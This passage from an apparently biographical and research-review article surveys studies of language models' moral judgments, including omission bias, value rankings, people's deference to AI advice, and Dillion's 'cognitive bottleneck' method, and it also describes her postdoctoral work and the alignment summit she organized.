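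Both biases appeared again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. In the last experiment, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while a version without chatbot training showed neither. Maier concluded that companies cannot detect these problems just by asking people how much they like a model's responses. Dillion's ratings cannot detect them either. Maier cited the finding that people rate models' advice slightly above an ethicist's, and warned that "this does not mean that their advice is actually more sound".

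Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, considered 13 dilemmas too few and built 218 pairs. In one pair, a friend is waiting for permission to put down a badly injured deer, and the model must say whether to have him do it. In the other version, the friend is about to put the deer down, and the model must say whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times keeps the deer alive in one case and lets it die in the other. The omission bias rate is the share of pairs with two such answers:

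omission bias rate = (pairs answered "no" and "no") / (all pairs)

All eight models showed some bias, but within each family the larger model showed less. Size here is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, in billions (B):

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12B) | 29.8% (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8B) | 11.0% (70B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9B) | 16.5% (27B) |

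These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate across models was about 30 percent on these, compared with 17 percent on a random sample of all their scenarios. "No" always means inaction in these pairs, so the rate also includes any general tendency to say "no". None of the eight models was among the best of 2026, and the trend with size gives some reason to expect less bias in those newer models.

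### Good answers and moral competence

Some critics distinguish moral performance, or giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which requires giving them in response to the morally relevant considerations. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested one requirement for weighing values against each other. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than desecrating a shrine, it should also judge cruelty worse than desecration. Otherwise its choices do not fit any ranking, even if its reasons for each choice sound good.

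The researchers gave each of five models 12 sets of paired moral violations and asked which violation in each pair was worse. In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's choices fit a single ranking, though often only weakly. Reversing the order of the pairs changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like people's. But these average rankings did not match any of the individual sets, which is another reason to be cautious about results based on averages, such as the 0.95 correlation from 2023.

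GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. The researchers ran all five models without the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do before answering. That reasoning might have made their choices more consistent. Human moral choices also change with the order of the options, so inconsistency alone does not show that a model is worse than a person.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the skeptics have overstated their case. In an earlier project, philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain, and models' free-form answers covered only part of them. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' free-form answers covered 68 to 72 percent.

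So the models could identify many considerations they left out of their answers. But a model with only 3 billion parameters reached 81 percent, which suggests this test does not separate strong models from weak ones very well. Zhu and Lazar also accept that weighing considerations is harder than identifying them.

Dillion's study cannot settle this dispute, because participants rated finished texts. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the papers they surveyed, including Dillion's, had tested whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis for its verdict. They also object that nearly all such tests present problems whose relevant features someone has already picked out. People who write to an advice column have also decided which facts to mention, although their letters are more realistic than trolley problems.

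### Whether people follow the advice

High ratings would matter less if people refused to take moral advice from a machine. Meincke and colleagues tested this with 642 online participants, whom they divided into three groups:

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | A human expert or an AI as adviser | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources | The more useful reply | 46.8% |
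| Both replies, without their sources | The more useful reply | 53.7% |

The large rise between the first two groups fits the idea that people become less averse to AI advice once they have read some. But the first group said whom they would rather ask for advice, while the second said which text was more useful, and this difference may explain part of the rise. The last two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so comparing them better isolates the effect of naming the sources, which lowered preference for the AI by about 7 percentage points.

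People may prefer a reply without acting on it or changing their minds. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) measured changes of mind in three British studies of everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man who has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

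In the first study, with 189 participants, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The advice had the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human philosopher, although participants rated the human as more trustworthy. In the second study, 490 people first chatted with an AI that gave either sensible or useless advice, such as daily interpretive dance for a struggling group project. Participants who got useless advice trusted the AI much less, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much. Trustworthiness ratings like those Dillion collected may therefore be a poor guide to an adviser's influence.

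The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for a selfish recommendation. A recommendation without reasons, lengthened with a summary of the dilemma, moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction, and adding good reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, moved answers about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people defer to AI advice as long as it seems good enough. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five.

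The longer advice in the laptop case may have added little because participants already knew the main reason to sell online, the extra $100, and the bare recommendation repeated it. The result is therefore not necessarily a sign of deference, which is a concern if people stop thinking a problem through for themselves. A better test of whether the AI's reasons can persuade people would be a dilemma in which it raises an important point that they tend to overlook.

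## Postdoctoral work in Vienna and Ohio

Since her doctorate, Dillion has done postdoctoral work with the psychologist Mirta Galesic at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna and with Gray, whose lab moved to Ohio State University in 2025. Her title in Vienna differs between profiles. The Penn State consortium's profile lists her as a postdoctoral researcher at both institutions. A photo caption on the Complexity Science Hub's own page lists her as an "Associate Faculty member", while the text below it gives no rank. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear which title is newer. The most recent dated description, from July 8, 2026, is in *Ohio State to host innovative summit on AI and human values* (2026), which lists her as a postdoctoral researcher.

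In Vienna, Dillion belongs to the Collective Minds research group, which Galesic has led with Henrik Olsson since 2023. Galesic studies how simple mental processes and people's social surroundings together produce complex social patterns, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *Mirta Galesic*. The group studies how families, parties and whole societies adapt their beliefs when circumstances change, and why they sometimes get stuck. It builds computer models of thinking and social ties and bases them on group experiments, large collections of text and longitudinal surveys, which follow the same people over time, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *Research Topics*. Dillion's earlier surveys of social networks and political hostility did not follow the same people over time.

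Some of her work with Gray is not about AI. In August 2025, she, Gray and his lab manager, Helen Devine, posted a preprint whose title states its main finding, *Pet owners often see dogs as soulmates and value them more than human lives* (Dillion, Devine and Gray, 2025). This finding is a little hard to explain with an account of morality based on perceived minds, since people generally think adult humans can suffer too. Owners' closeness to a particular dog probably matters as well as their beliefs about what dogs can feel.

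### Cognitive bottlenecks

Snoswell and colleagues complained that nobody studying moral advice from models had checked whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis for its verdict. Dillion's preprint *Making AI More Trustworthy and Morally Aligned by Integrating Human Cognition* proposes one way around this problem, the "cognitive bottleneck", which makes the model commit to its reasons first and then calculates the verdict from them.

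In the standard setup, called "end-to-end" in the preprint, a model reads a scenario and gives it a moral score. With a bottleneck, the model first rates the scenario on a few psychological features, such as how much harm there is, how intentional the act was and how vulnerable the victim is. The score then depends on those ratings. The features come from research on human moral judgment, and harm, intent and vulnerability are the core of Gray's theory.

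Suppose a landlord turns off an elderly tenant's heating in January to make her move out. In a second version, the boiler breaks down and the landlord is waiting for a part. All the numbers below and the two rules for turning ratings into a score are invented. Features are rated from 0 to 10, and scores range from 0 (not wrong) to -4 (very immoral).

| | Heating turned off on purpose | Boiler breaks down |
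|---|---|---|
| End-to-end score | -3.4 | -0.5 |
| Harm | 7 | 7 |
| Intention | 9 | 1 |
| Vulnerability | 8 | 8 |
| Bottleneck score, averaging the ratings | -3.2 | -2.1 |
| Bottleneck score, multiplying the ratings | -2.0 | -0.2 |

The averaging rule divides the mean rating by 10 and multiplies the result by -4. The multiplying rule divides each rating by 10, then multiplies the three results together and by -4. A reader who disagrees with the end-to-end score of -3.4 has no ratings to examine. With the bottleneck, she can see that the model rated the tenant's vulnerability at 8. If she thinks 4 would be fairer because the tenant can go to a warm flat next door, she can work out that the averaging rule would then give about -2.7.

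The example also shows that even with good features, the result depends on how they are combined. If they are averaged, the landlord is judged to have done wrong when a boiler breaks, because high harm and vulnerability make up for the missing intention. Multiplying them avoids this and is closer to Gray's idea that a typical wrong needs both an agent and a victim, but it results in a milder judgment of the deliberate act.

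A short list of features can also leave out something important. A dentist who pulls a frightened child's tooth intentionally causes pain to someone vulnerable. If the model rates the harm at 6, the bottleneck produces the judgment that the dentist acted wrongly. If it rates the harm at 1 because the treatment is justified, the final answer is right, but the model has already made the moral judgment in rating the harm, and nobody can see how.

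### Accuracy and trust

Dillion's team tested the method on several language models and moral frameworks, which specify the features that matter in a moral judgment. A framework based on Haidt's theory, for example, would include loyalty, authority and purity as well as harm. The team found that models captured human moral judgments better when their focus was narrowed to a few key features. The method requires only a prompt, with no extra training or data.

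The improvement is somewhat surprising, because the whole scenario contains more information than three numbers. A plausible explanation is that some of the extra information is distracting. Schröder and colleagues had found that models' moral ratings barely moved when changing a word reversed the meaning of a familiar scenario. Having a model rate intention separately might lead it to give such a word more weight, though it could also get the intention wrong in the same way.

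People also rated the bottleneck models as more transparent and trustworthy than the end-to-end ones. The preprint starts from people's mistrust of AI's moral decisions, which it attributes partly to opaque processes that differ from human reasoning. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that many surveyed users considered it "essential" that an AI reason as they do when its rationale for a judgment or action mattered to them.

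As in the study of GPT-4o's advice, though, these findings are about perceptions. People may trust a score more because it comes with familiar-looking reasons, even if the reasons are bad. Researchers could check this by showing some participants ratings that do not lead to the score beside them. If trust stayed as high, the display would reassure people without helping them spot mistakes.

### An earlier method from 2023

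In a workshop paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum (2023) had already proposed using a language model to read a scenario and something simpler to judge it. They wanted to combine psychologists' formal models of moral judgment, which are easy to inspect but cannot read ordinary language, with language models, which read it very well but are hard to inspect.

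In a longer paper of the same name, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) used 148 scenarios about breaking rules. In one, somebody who is about to vomit skips the line for a bathroom. In another, a child jumps into a pool to escape a bee, although the camp has banned cannonballing to keep splashes from ruining the art in a nearby tent. Many people had judged each scenario, so the researchers could predict the proportion who found the act acceptable.

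They tried three versions. In one, GPT-4 chose the important features itself and rated them, and a linear regression, which gives each feature a weight, turned the ratings into a prediction. Another used features from earlier psychological studies instead, such as whether the children in the tent would be distracted. The last also replaced the regression with a psychological model where one existed. For a stranger who pays a man called Hank to damage his neighbor's property, that model was

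p = 1 / (1 + e^(-γ(offer - β × cost)))

where p is the predicted probability that people accept the act, "offer" is the payment, "cost" is the price of undoing the damage, and γ and β are constants. The act becomes more acceptable as the payment grows relative to the damage, presumably because Hank could compensate the neighbor and still have money left.

The table gives each method's accuracy and its average error, the typical gap between the predicted and the real proportion on a scale from 0 to 1:

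| Method | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best, an older model with a moral reasoning prompt | 66% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 alone | 84% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chooses and rates features, regression predicts | 83% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 rates psychologists' features, regression predicts | 84% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 rates psychologists' features, psychological model predicts where available | 84% | 0.11 |
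| People rate the features, psychological model predicts | 88% | 0.08 |

The 2023 abstract reports an accuracy gain of 18 points over the previous best. But GPT-4 alone achieved nearly the same gain, so most of it probably came from the newer language model. The features helped much more in reducing the average error. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, because the regressions were fitted to human judgments and GPT-4 alone was not. Dillion's method omits this fitting, which makes it easier to use but leaves open how much weight each feature should get.

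Psychological theory also added little on this test, since the features GPT-4 chose worked almost as well as the psychologists' own, and the two lists overlapped considerably. If any sensible list of features improves a model's answers, cognitive bottlenecks may help because they break the problem into parts rather than because they match human psychology. But when the researchers had GPT-4 break the problem up in prose, by reasoning in steps before answering, its accuracy fell to 72 percent with a prompt based on moral theory and to 80 percent with a general one.

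Theory was more useful in a second experiment, about fishing. One person who uses a powerful new hook does little damage, but if everyone used it, the fish would die out. People judge such cases partly by asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the hook did so. GPT-4 alone did not account for the relevant facts and got half the cases right. When GPT-4 only estimated the consequences and a psychological model of this reasoning used those estimates to make the judgments, the combination got every case right, and the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.66 to 0.92.

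Kwon and colleagues also found that GPT-4 estimated the cost of repairing damage well, while people often guessed too high. With invented constants of γ = 0.002 and β = 2 and an offer of $1,000, the formula for Hank predicts that 69 percent of people will accept the act if the repair costs $300, but only 40 percent if they imagine that it costs $600. If the true cost is $300, a language model using the correct cost would then predict their judgment badly. For the same reason, a bottleneck meant to match human judgment needs ratings that reproduce people's mistakes, which someone looking for good moral advice may not want.

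Another project, *Morality is Contextual* (2025), combines human data with features that language models extract from groups of similar situations. For comparison, end-to-end models had to place each of six kinds of action in one of three categories. Their answers generally matched people's only 44 to 46 percent of the time, versus about a third for random guessing. One small Llama model often failed to return any of the three answers. These results support the case for more structure, but they do not show that an untrained bottleneck would do as well, because this method learns from human judgments.

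### Ratings and the inside of the model

Researchers can also measure how much of the variation in a model's moral scores its feature ratings explain. A high share would not show that the model used harm, intention and vulnerability to reach its end-to-end score. The model might first classify an act as bad overall, and that classification could then produce both the low moral score and the high harm rating. Gray's theory of human judgment faces the same difficulty, because people who already condemn an act may then look for a victim.

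In the bottleneck, the ratings certainly come before the score, and the score depends on them, so the last step is transparent. But how the model gets from the words of the scenario to a vulnerability rating of 8 is still hidden.

To learn about that route, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity. Earlier work summarized in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear method could detect moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, in the activity of models' middle layers. But information can be present in a model without affecting its answer. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tests for such an effect by changing the model's internal activity. The researchers ran 14 open models on 73 pairs of nearly identical prompts ending in "is morally". They copied the output of individual attention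 heads, which move information between words, from one version of a prompt into the other. In every model, copying the output of some heads changed the moral answer.

Even this did not establish what those heads respond to. A head that changes the answer might respond to moral content, to evaluations of any kind, or only to a cue word such as "morally", so the researchers added more controls to distinguish these possibilities. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Still, unlike feature ratings, this kind of experiment can show which parts of a model affect its moral answers.

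### Public statements on alignment

In a talk for Future Day 2026, Dillion said that models track human moral judgments well but need more moral pluralism (room for more than one moral outlook). She also called for a better understanding of how models reach their answers, and for closer collaboration between people who study humans and people who build machines.

The claim that models track moral judgments well is fair for average ratings of familiar scenarios, but tests with reworded scenarios show that it does not hold everywhere. There is strong evidence that pluralism is needed, some of it from WorldValuesBench, the international test Dillion helped build.

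Bottlenecks could make a model more pluralistic, but the method depends on a dispute within moral psychology. If Gray is right that people differ mainly over who is vulnerable, a developer could keep the scoring rule and change the vulnerability ratings to represent different groups. For people who see the environment as fragile, drilling in the Arctic would get a high vulnerability rating and a worse score. If Haidt is right that people differ in their moral values, the developer would need to change the features or their weights. Comparing both versions with the judgments of real groups would also test the two theories.

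Dillion acted on the call for collaboration by organizing the Mind and Machine Alignment Summit with Gray and Devine, held in Columbus from July 19 to 21, 2026. The event's page, *Mind & Machine Alignment Summit* (2026), describes it as a meeting of social scientists and AI leaders where people could bring unfinished project ideas as well as talks, to get feedback and find collaborators. The summit also had a free public discussion, which Ohio State covered in *Expert panel discusses how to make AI work*.

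In the university's announcement, Dillion called aligning AI with human values and interests "one of the most important problems of our age" and said the problem had two sides, AI and people. In her papers, moral alignment means agreement between a model's moral judgments and people's. Studying people is therefore part of the technical problem, because a developer has to know what moral judgments people make, and how much they disagree, before measuring whether a model agrees with them.
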